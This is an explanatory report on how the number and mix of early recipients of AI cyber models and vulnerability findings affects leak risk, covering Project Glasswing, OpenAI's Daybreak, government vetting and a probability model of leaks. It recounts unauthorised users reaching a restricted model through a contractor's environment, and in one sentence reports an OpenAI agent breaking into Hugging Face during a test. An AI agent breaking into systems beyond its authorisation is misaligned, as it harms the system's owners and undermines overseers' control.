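# How the number and mix of early recipients affects the risk that AI cyber findings and tools leak

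## What is shared early, with whom, and what counts as a leak?

In an early-access programme, an AI developer gives chosen defenders the details of software flaws, or tools for finding them, before the public gets either. The defenders include companies that write widely used software, security firms, open-source foundations, government agencies and individual researchers. OpenAI started one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing. A recipient is an organisation or verified individual that a programme has admitted, and the recipient pool is all of a programme's recipients at a given time. Adding a recipient brings the tools to more code that needs repair, but it also adds a place from which secrets can leak.

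### Why defenders go first

Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack through it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the attacking side of that skill in the model that Anthropic shares through Project Glasswing. Models tried to write exploits, meaning code that attacks through a flaw, for flaws in the Firefox 147 web browser that its maker, Mozilla, had since patched. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and the general gains in coding and reasoning that made it better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. Anthropic was testing its own product, but an outside user has reported strong results in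 defense. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the browser's engineers describe fixing 271 flaws that the model had identified, 180 of which they rated high in severity.

Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, a serious flaw found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though many of those reports were only weeks old. Users must then install the patch. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, points out that telling the public about a flaw before a remedy exists can give attackers the advantage. The people who fix a flaw therefore need to know about it before everyone else.

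In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other AI developers to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Until then, a developer that is ahead can offer defenders a head start, which begins when a recipient gets access and ends when the patch for a flaw comes out or the developer opens the model to everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls this the "defender's window". Developers still give some recipients early access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

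*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy report that calls favouring defenders "differential access", argues against keeping a cyber-capable model from everyone. Attackers may get similar abilities by using open models just behind the frontier, stealing an advanced model or building their own, and defenders with nothing comparable then fall behind. The report's example schemes range from a tightly held system that has very few users and tests other organisations' defences for them, to monitored access for many security researchers. It generally advises admitting fewer users as the capability grows more dangerous, and accepts that a narrow pool gives up some of the defensive benefit.

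A weakness of the plan is that a head start helps only to the extent that flaws get patched during it. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up, and another 827 confirmed serious flaws were awaiting disclosure. If a programme finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them, it accumulates secret, unfixed flaws, and a leak can do more damage as their number grows.

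### What recipients may hold

The simplest thing to share is a finding, the details of a software flaw that is not yet public or not yet patched. In the procedure Carlini and colleagues describe, the model writes a report on each flaw with steps for reproducing it and proof-of-concept code, working code that shows the flaw can be exploited. This code saves defenders the work of checking whether the report is true. It also saves attackers work, though often less than might be expected. Mozilla notes that a single serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence and an attacker generally has to chain several exploits.

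A finding can still help an attacker after a patch exists, because some users are slow to update. For that reason, Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed reports private for several months after it ships a fix.

Recipients may also have scanning tools. In May 2026 Anthropic began giving qualifying customers' security teams, on request, the tools that it and its partners had built around Mythos Preview: written instructions for recurring tasks, a program that maps a codebase and sends copies of the model to search it, and another that identifies the parts an attacker would target. These tools don't include the model, but they help their holder get more out of whatever model they have. Mozilla's engineers found that once their own search pipeline was running, swapping in a newer model was trivial. An outsider who obtained such a tool could presumably swap in a newer model too.

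More often the recipient gets an account on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary model refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw, the version for verified defenders writes one for use in a test environment, and the most permissive version will also run it against a live target that the defender has authority to test. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a more restricted arrangement, in which customers receive the model's results but cannot instruct it. They can have it scan code they own and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask it for an attack. This removes much of the danger that someone will direct the model to cause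 harm, though the list of flaws can still leak like any other findings.

Finally, a recipient could hold the model file itself and run it on its own computers. Leaking the file is more serious than leaking access to an account, because a developer can close an account but cannot recall a copied file.

### Leaks, and what is not a leak

A leak occurs when a finding or tool reaches someone the programme did not authorise. This can happen in four very different ways, each illustrated with an invented example.

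A finding or tool can leak by accident, on purpose, through theft, or because a law compels a company to disclose it. An engineer at a router manufacturer might copy a finding into a bug tracker without noticing that new entries are public by default, and a stranger reads it that evening. At a security firm, an employee who is about to resign sells proof-of-concept code to a broker. Intruders break into a hospital-software company's old mail server and read every report that is waiting for a patch. A fourth company has an office in a country with a mandatory disclosure law, which obliges companies to tell a government about flaws they learn of, and its lawyers file the details with a ministry on time. Nobody at that company has been careless or dishonest, but the finding has still leaked. If the programme had known of the law and agreed beforehand that the ministry could see the reports,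 the ministry would have been one more early recipient, and the filing would not have been a leak.

A leak need not cause harm. In one leak in April 2026, outsiders reached Mythos Preview with the credentials of someone working for an Anthropic contractor and reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Secrecy can also end without a leak. If a criminal group finds the same flaw with its own tools, the defenders lose their head start even though every recipient kept quiet.

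Misuse by an authorised user is a separate problem from a leak. If a tester at an approved firm uses his own account to break into a competitor's network, he has done harm with the tool, but nobody new has gained access to it. The two problems also have different remedies. OpenAI requires login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), which makes it harder for an outsider to take over an account. It also blocks certain requests even from approved defenders, including credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems, which limits what an insider can do. An act can be both misuse and a leak, for example if the tester runs searches for a friend outside the programme and passes on the findings.

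### How large is a pool?

Developers count their early recipients in different units. Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partner organisations and invited about 150 more in June 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures do not show which programme lets more people see a finding. A single recipient may also be a multinational body. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving NATO's core institutions access to cyber models through the alliance's communications agency.

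Besides the number of organisations, at least three other numbers matter. The first is the number of employees. Most of them will never see a finding, but an intruder who takes over any of their laptops may gain a first foothold in the network. The second is the number of people with working accounts. The third is the number of people who work with them, including colleagues without accounts who write, review or test the patches, as well as outside contractors and suppliers. Anthropic, for example, used six outside research firms to check the model's reports on open-source software. Suppliers can also host the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* explains that participants can reach it through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI says it may see less of who is using a model, and why, when the access runs through another company's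 platform.

Suppose a programme admits 50 recipients: 10 large software companies, 25 medium-sized firms and 15 small open-source foundations, with the following numbers of people at each.

| Type of recipient | Organisations | Employees, each | Account holders, each | Other staff who see findings, each | Outside contractors and suppliers' staff, each | People with some access, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
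| Large company | 10 | 50,000 | 40 | 200 | 30 | 2,700 |
| Medium-sized firm | 25 | 2,000 | 10 | 40 | 8 | 1,450 |
| Small foundation | 15 | 20 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 180 |
| Whole pool | 50 | 550,300 in all | 695 in all | 3,120 in all | 515 in all | 4,330 |

The size of the same pool is 50, 695, 4,330 or more than half a million, depending on who is counted. The middle two figures are guesses, but not unreasonably high ones. At Mozilla alone, over 100 people contributed code to the repair effort, and others triaged flaws and managed the releases. If each medium-sized firm in the example had 100 insiders with access instead of 50, the total of 4,330 would rise to 5,580. The figure for large companies may be much too low. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* quotes a WIRED interview in which Mozilla's Holley said engineering leaders at very large companies had told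 him they would move thousands of engineers onto this work. His evidence is second-hand and describes plans, and an engineer who works on repairs doesn't necessarily have an account.

In the example, the ten large companies are a fifth of the recipients but have 62 per cent of the people. Admitting one more large company adds 270 people, while admitting five more foundations adds 60. A developer that counts only organisations would mistake adding the foundations for the riskier step. The number of people is also an imperfect measure, because some know more than others. Someone who patched one flaw can leak only that flaw, while an account holder may be able to produce new findings every day. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* recommends giving details early to those who need them to write the patch, and later to companies that only install it.

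### Why the risk builds up

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. The software industry's convention, which Anthropic follows, is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Suppose all 50 recipients in the invented pool hold the same finding for the full 90 days. The secret must then be kept for 4,500 organisation-days, or nearly 390,000 person-days, and one failure on any of them can end it, however long the secret has already held. CERT/CC therefore treats both the number of parties and the length of the embargo as sources of leak risk. It considers a short embargo the more reliable protection, because a coordinator who wants to reach every affected company often cannot limit the number of parties. It also notes that even a case with only a few companies can quickly involve hundreds of people.

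The benefits also build up, because a flaw that a recipient has fixed stays fixed whatever leaks later. A leak on day 89 should therefore do less damage than one on day 2, provided the recipients used the time to fix flaws. The danger from any one finding also fades once most users have the patch. The danger from the programme as a whole does not fade in this way while recipients keep searching, because new findings replace the old ones and the accounts stay open.

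Before adding early recipients, a developer needs to know how much each added recipient and each added month raises the chance of at least one leak, and which recipients raise it most. It can then judge whether the next recipient is likely to fix enough software to justify the extra risk.

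## How large have AI cyber access programmes become, and what has leaked?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 within two months of its launch in April 2026, while OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber expanded to thousands of people. Only one leak from these programmes has become public. In April, Mythos Preview was accessed through an Anthropic contractor, who would not have been counted among the project's partners. Over the same months, the US government gained some influence over who may join, though how much is still unclear.

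### Glasswing's first 200 organisations

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It had also given more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview, but did not name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so a leak could have happened before the public knew of the project. Anthropic also expected partners to share information and good practice with one another where they could. If they share details of unpatched flaws as well as methods for finding them, each partner will also hold some of the others' secrets.

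At the end of April, Anthropic was planning to enlarge the pool for the first time by admitting about 70 more companies, for a total of about 120, but the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal broke the story and Bloomberg confirmed it with an unnamed official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The administration feared misuse of the model and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, was already using Mythos Preview.

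Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was in talks with the government about bringing in more parties. In the part Axios quotes, the spokesperson did not address the security concern.

Only the security concern relates to leaks, and only loosely, because misuse by an approved company is not a leak. Still, the timing suggests that officials were thinking about leaks. News of the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview had come out about a week earlier, and The Next Web says it made the government more anxious about any further expansion.

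Five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, twice the increase the White House had objected to. The extension followed several weeks of work with Anthropic's partners, the security industry and the US government, but the announcement does not explain what happened to the objection. Each new organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, so the number able to use the model on 2 June may have been closer to 50 than to 200.

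Anthropic chose the newcomers mainly because an attack on them could do great damage. Many work in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reason to expect large benefits from admitting them. But it is little guide to how well they keep secrets, so the security requirements matter, and the announcement does not list them.

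It does not name the new members either. CyberScoop, a trade publication, heard from sources that they included Netskope, a cloud-security firm, and Rubrik, a data-management firm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. Not publishing the list gives attackers fewer obvious targets, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the members as a group can protect what they hold.

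The pool of recipients can shrink as well as grow. A US export-control directive of 12 June cut off access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic at first restored it only for a set of US organisations, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In August Anthropic was again adding members to Glasswing together with the government. The June total of about 200 appears to be the last public count, but the company expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

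### OpenAI's larger and looser pool

OpenAI wanted many recipients from the start. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* quotes a post in which the company called it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI prefers to admit anyone who passes its checks. When the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses a security request, the refusal can include an invitation to apply to Trusted Access for Cyber.

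The size of this pool is known only roughly. OpenAI has given figures of thousands of people and hundreds of teams. CyberScoop wrote of "thousands of individuals and organizations", which could mean ten times as many organisations as OpenAI had announced, but OpenAI has not confirmed that thousands of organisations have access. Its May description of the programme gave no number.

Measured by users, Glasswing may not have been much smaller. If its first 50 organisations had each given accounts to 40 employees, 2,000 people would have been able to use Mythos Preview. The bigger difference in May was what a thief would have gained from a stolen account. Mythos Preview was not available to the public in any form, so a thief would have obtained abilities he could not buy. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and even GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, was not meant to be significantly more capable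 than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer security requests. Fewer refusals would help an attacker, but probably less than a more capable model would.

OpenAI also gave the more permissive version to fewer people. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger identity checks and closer monitoring, and advised most security teams to use the middle level. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to switch on extra account protections. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. OpenAI did not mention any inspection to confirm this in its post.

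By then the programme was part of Daybreak, a wider OpenAI initiative that combines its models with Codex, its coding agent, to find and repair flaws. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that Daybreak gained two tiers of its own in August, and that the higher tier gives partners a more advanced cybersecurity model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names the tiers as Blue and Red and the model as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only to approved users.

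The mix of recipients then began to change. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September, committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that run essential services. The company would start with American water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and expand to partner countries within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI commits $1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Keeping a secret in a town government is very different from keeping one at Cisco or Cloudflare, which were both already in the programme in May.

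On the same day, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable model yet. Only a few approved customers got GPT-6 Cyber at first, so widening Daybreak did not give everyone in it the new generation's strongest cyber features. OpenAI has in effect been running one large pool of recipients and one small one, and a single headcount for "Daybreak" would mix them up.

A count of recipients also doesn't show how heavily each one uses the models. NATO may count as a single recipient, yet OpenAI reports that the alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month. That volume doesn't show how many people used the models, but one or two analysts could hardly read the results. OpenAI has also provided its cyber models to ENISA and to the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak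 to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's computer emergency team used the models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers, which MikroTik then fixed. Router owners benefited from the repairs, but for a time a government team in Warsaw, as well as the manufacturer, had details of six unpatched flaws.

Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare take part in both developers' programmes, and so does ENISA, if the Financial Times is right. Adding the two programmes' participant numbers together would count these organisations twice, and an intruder who broke into one of them might reach both developers' models.

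### Who chooses the "trusted partners"?

On 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed an executive order that lets AI companies voluntarily show the government new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order applies to "covered frontier models", models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process.

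*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that a developer may first ask the government whether its model is covered. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The agencies had until 1 August to design the details. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, notes that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so on paper the government may help to choose recipients but cannot veto them.

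In July CNBC reported that the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval, citing two people familiar with the matter (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). One of them said that Gold Eagle, a new programme that collects reports of software flaws found with AI, would put the White House in charge of approving companies. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said participation was voluntary.

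The two accounts can both be true, because a company may have a legal right to refuse and still think it unwise, especially in the weeks after the government had blocked one of its own models or a competitor's. OpenAI had said in June that it would limit new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests. Later evidence supports a government role in choosing some recipients, but is weaker evidence for government control over whole lists. Anthropic says in its October rules that it reviews applicants for its most permissive level of access in collaboration with the US government, but mentions no such collaboration for the two levels below.

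Outsiders cannot check this because the White House kept the finished framework private. Companies that attended its August briefings learned the contents, but it was still unclear who the trusted partners were or whether they could include foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework excludes open models, and that during the 30-day review it limits employees' access, requires high-security storage and calls for detailed logs of who uses a model. Various administration officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

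These arrangements affect leak risk in two ways. First, the government itself becomes a recipient, and it consists of many agencies. In April, the NSA was using Mythos Preview while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects critical US systems, reportedly had no access, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* notes. Each additional agency adds staff who could leak, although good logs would help to trace a leak afterwards.

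Second, people can only agree on what counts as a leak if they agree on who has permission. For example, a developer might give a new model to a friendly country's cyber agency, and a White House official might then object that the agency was never on the list. The official would consider this a leak caused by the developer, but the developer would not, because the agency was on its own list.

### Limits on the number of users

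Anthropic now limits people instead of counting organisations. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given approved security teams looser safeguards on weaker models. Its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three levels of access, all of which include Mythos-class models.

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Main security conditions |
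|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Identity check, login with more than one factor, access keys that change at least weekly |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Also phishing-resistant login, background checks, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic |
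| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices, and a review with the US government |

The most dangerous permissions thus go to the fewest people, as *Asymmetry by Design* advises. The limits also put a rough ceiling on the pool. Glasswing's existing members move to Specialized Access, and if all of the roughly 200 organisations did so and each used its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have accounts at that level. Administrators count towards the limit, and on Anthropic's own platform an organisation that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it complies again.

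The real number could be higher or lower than 5,000. Many organisations will not need 25 accounts, but a company with several separate Anthropic accounts applies separately for each, so a large one might obtain more than one set of places. The limits also don't cover people who see findings without using the model, such as the third parties that Anthropic said in June were working with its partners to sort through what the model had found.

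Below the top level, the pool may grow quickly. Defense Access is open to individual researchers, has no default limit on users and has a two-day target for decisions. Anthropic has tightened some of its conditions, and from 15 December users need phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived keys. But under the guide, organisations attest that they have several of the controls, including background checks at the higher levels. How much these conditions reduce the chance of a leak depends on how honestly and carefully applicants answer.

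Findings can also reach the recipients' customers. A security firm can get separate approval to use Claude on behalf of clients if its own staff operate the model and review what the clients receive. In August, Anthropic also began working with security companies that want to build Mythos 5 into their products. These clients cannot instruct the model, but any of them could expose a list of flaws by leaving it in an unsecured inbox.

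There is also far more to leak than in the spring. In May Anthropic and its partners had found just over ten thousand serious flaws. By October the number rated high or critical had passed 33,000, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. A survey of a limited number of Glasswing's partners found that they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds between April and July, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times as large. Many of these flaws have been patched and no longer need to be secret, but the public totals do not show how many.

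### The April access to Mythos Preview

The leak that became public in April involved a tool, the hosted model, but no findings are reported to have leaked. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day of the announcement. The group reportedly got in by using one member's position at an Anthropic contractor and guessing where Anthropic kept the model.

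Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm that the access took place, when it began or how many people had it.

The remaining details come from Bloomberg's sources, including the group itself. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports their account that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. According to Tech Brew, a member also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The group knew what it had done, but it also had reasons to exaggerate its reach and play down any harm, so the claim that it only built simple websites deserves as much caution as the claim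 about other models.

The investigation does not seem to have produced a public result. It was still open when Jungco described it in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, and the vendor's name was unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's records support the group's story, how long the access lasted after 21 April, or whether anyone else had used the same route.

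### Was a leak bound to happen?

David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software-security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, "It was bound to happen." He reasoned that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

The April case is poor evidence for this argument, though the argument is plausible in general because each additional person with access could make a mistake. The leak reportedly happened on the first day, before Anthropic had added anyone to the announced partners, and it went through an Anthropic contractor. If Glasswing had begun with five partners instead of 50, the same person would presumably have had the same job at the contractor, and the group could have made the same guess.

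Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 50 partners with 40 account holders each, and that 100 employees of contractors can also reach the model. Doubling the number of partners raises the account holders from 2,000 to 4,000 and leaves the contractors' staff at 100. This increases the risk of a leak if the weak point is among the partners, but if it is among the contractors' staff, refusing to expand does not reduce the risk, and the developer would do better to find out which of the 100 still need access.

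Lindner could reply that the two groups do not grow independently. A larger programme needs more people to run it, and some of them will work for outside firms, like the researchers who check the model's open-source reports for Anthropic. If Anthropic hires more contractors as it admits more partners, growth also raises the risk indirectly. Anthropic has not said how many contractors' employees could reach Mythos Preview, so it is impossible to judge how strong this effect is. Lindner was right to count people rather than companies, but his count also left out the person who mattered in the April incident.

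He went further and said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. The reported ease of the method makes it more believable that a capable intelligence service could have used it, but it is not evidence that one did.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* blames the practice of restricting a model through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. That explanation fits the known facts better than the number of partners does. In an earlier lapse, Fortune first learned that Mythos existed from details in a publicly accessible database. This was not a leak in the sense used here, because the details were neither a finding nor a tool, but again the information could get out without a partner.

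No leak through a partner seems to have become public in the eight weeks between launch and expansion, nor one through a recipient of either company's programme between September and early December. The partners' record is short, however. Fifty organisations with access for eight weeks add up to about 7.7 recipient-years, where one recipient-year is one organisation with access for one year. In the summer's best-known incident, an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during one of OpenAI's own tests, and no recipient was involved.

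A lack of reported leaks is weak evidence of safety, because leaks can stay hidden. The April access became public because the people responsible talked to a reporter. A spy or criminal with the same access would have kept quiet, and no count of leaks would include his employer. Anthropic's newer rules do not remove this doubt. The background checks and limits on users in its guide apply to organisations that join the programme, and the guide does not say whether the company's own contractors must meet them.

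## How does the chance of a leak grow with recipients and time?

The chance of at least one leak depends mainly on the number of recipients multiplied by the time they have access. If each recipient leaks once in a hundred years on average, a programme with 50 recipients has a 39 per cent chance of a leak within a year. A programme with 200 recipients reaches the same chance in three months. This rate is illustrative, and the real one could be much higher or lower.

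### From one recipient to many

Suppose two recipients each independently have a 1 per cent chance of leaking a finding during an embargo. The chance that both keep it secret is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is 1.99 per cent. This is slightly less than 2 per cent because adding the two chances would double-count the cases in which both recipients leak.

If n recipients each have a chance p of leaking, the chance that they all keep the secret is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. This gives:

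chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

CERT/CC works through an example in which each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. The chance of a leak is about 1 per cent with 10 parties, 10 per cent with 100, and 63 per cent with 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the 2021 flaws in Log4j, a widely used logging program. With that many parties, the same calculation gives 81 per cent.

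The chance of a leak rises fastest with the first parties and then levels off, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. CERT/CC's statement that the chance "increases exponentially with the number of parties" is easy to misread, because the exponential change is in the chance of no leak, which shrinks. In CERT/CC's example, each of the first ten parties adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a leak, while each party between the hundredth and the thousandth adds about 0.06 on average.

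### Adding time

The chance of a leak per embargo is hard to use when recipients hold access for different lengths of time. We can instead use a leak rate, r, which is the expected number of leaks per recipient per year. A rate of 0.01, or 1 per cent, means one leak per 100 recipient-years on average.

If a recipient leaks at a rate of r per year, the chance that it leaks in any one week is about r/52, so the chance that it goes a whole year without leaking is about (1 − r/52)^52. Using days or hours instead of weeks barely changes the result, which approaches exp(−r) as the intervals get shorter, where exp(x) means 2.718... raised to the power x. The chance of no leak over T years is exp(−rT).

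This means that p in the first formula equals 1 − exp(−rT). The chance that all n recipients keep the secret is exp(−rT) multiplied by itself n times, which is exp(−nrT), and so:

cumulative leak risk = 1 − exp(−nrT)

Engineers use the same formula to predict when machines will fail. It appears in *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The product nrT is the expected number of leaks.

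The formula holds only if all recipients have the same leak rate and leak independently, meaning that a leak at one doesn't change the chance of a leak at another. Real recipients differ in security and may share a supplier, which can change the result considerably.

The formula also requires a constant leak rate, which is doubtful for a new programme. NIST recommends it for the long middle part of a product's life, after the early failures and before parts wear out. An early-access programme in its first months is still in the early-failure period. The April access to Mythos Preview reportedly began on the day of the announcement, which fits an early failure, though one case cannot establish a pattern.

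A constant rate also means that a secret gets no safer with age. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used a model of this kind to show that a large conspiracy would soon come to light. If about 53,000 employees of public health bodies were hiding something, his model gives a 50 per cent chance of exposure within 171 weeks and a 75 per cent chance within 342. A secret that survives the first 171 weeks still has a 50 per cent chance of exposure in the next 171.

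### What a rate of 1 per cent would mean

The table applies the formula to four sizes of programme, assuming a rate of 1 per cent per recipient-year. The row for 12 matches the number of launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, as counted in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The rows for 50 and 200 match the programme's size in April and June, and the row for 400 shows the effect of another doubling. The three-month period is close to the 90-day head start for major software developers that *Asymmetry by Design* suggests as a possible industry norm.

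| Recipients | Risk over three months | Risk over one year | Expected leaks in one year | Mean time to first leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 11% | 0.12 | 8.3 years |
| 50 | 12% | 39% | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 200 | 39% | 86% | 2 | 6 months |
| 400 | 63% | 98% | 4 | 3 months |

Putting p = 1 per cent directly into the first formula gives 87 per cent for 200 recipients over a year instead of 86. The results differ because a rate of 1 per cent a year corresponds to a chance of 0.995 per cent.

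The mean time to the first leak is 1 divided by nr. This follows from a standard result in *INSY 7380 Reference*, Auburn University's course notes on reliability, that the rates of independent streams of events add up when the streams are combined. Fifty recipients at 0.01 leaks a year each therefore produce 0.5 leaks a year together, or one every two years on average. Most such programmes would have their first leak sooner than that, because a few very long waits pull up the mean. Half would have it within 17 months, and 63 per cent within two years. With 200 recipients, half would have it within a little over four months.

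All these figures depend on the assumed rate. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, 200 recipients would have an 18 per cent chance of a leak in a year instead of 86 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, even the 12 launch partners would have a 70 per cent chance. A tenfold error in the rate changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the number of recipients, and the rate is far harder to find out.

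The rate and the number of recipients must also use the same unit, whether organisations or account holders. If 50 organisations each have 40 account holders, a yearly rate of 1 per cent per organisation equals 0.025 per cent per account holder, and both give 0.5 expected leaks a year. Multiplying the 2,000 account holders by the rate for organisations would give 20, which is 40 times too many.

The table leaves out leaks that do not come through a recipient, such as the April access. If a developer's own staff and contractors cause 0.1 leaks a year, they account for 45 per cent of expected leaks in a programme with 12 recipients, but 5 per cent in one with 200.

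### Fewer recipients or less time

In the formula, the number of recipients and the time affect the risk only through their product, the exposure. Fifty recipients for a year, 200 for three months and 600 for one month all amount to 50 recipient-years, which carries a 39 per cent risk of a leak. Grimes's results show the same trade-off. His telecoms conspiracy has about 40 times as many members as his public health one and reaches a 50 per cent chance of being revealed in 5 weeks instead of 171, so both take roughly ten million person-weeks to reach that point.

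This supports CERT/CC's advice to consider a shorter embargo when a case involves many parties. Fifty recipients holding a finding for 90 days create the same exposure as 200 holding it for about 22 days, or 1,643 holding it for less than three days.

A coordinator can offset the risk from added recipients by shortening the embargo, as long as it still leaves time to write the patch. When serious flaws take an average of two weeks to patch, a three-day embargo would keep the leak risk low, but most flaws would become public before anyone had fixed them. Once the embargo is as short as patching allows, each added recipient raises the risk of a leak.

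### A pool that grows

In most programmes, the number of recipients changes over time. NIST suggests handling a changing rate by dividing the time into periods and treating the rate as constant within each. The same method works for a changing number of recipients.

Glasswing had about 50 organisations for its first eight weeks, which is 7.7 recipient-years. It then had about 200 for the 18 weeks until the merger in October, which adds 200 × 18/52, or 69.2. At the assumed rate, the total of about 77 recipient-years gives 0.77 expected leaks and a 54 per cent chance of at least one.

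The second stretch made up about two thirds of the time but nine tenths of the exposure. The risk would have been 22 per cent if Anthropic had stayed at 50 organisations for all 26 weeks, and 39 per cent if it had grown in June to only 120, the number in the plan that the White House opposed.

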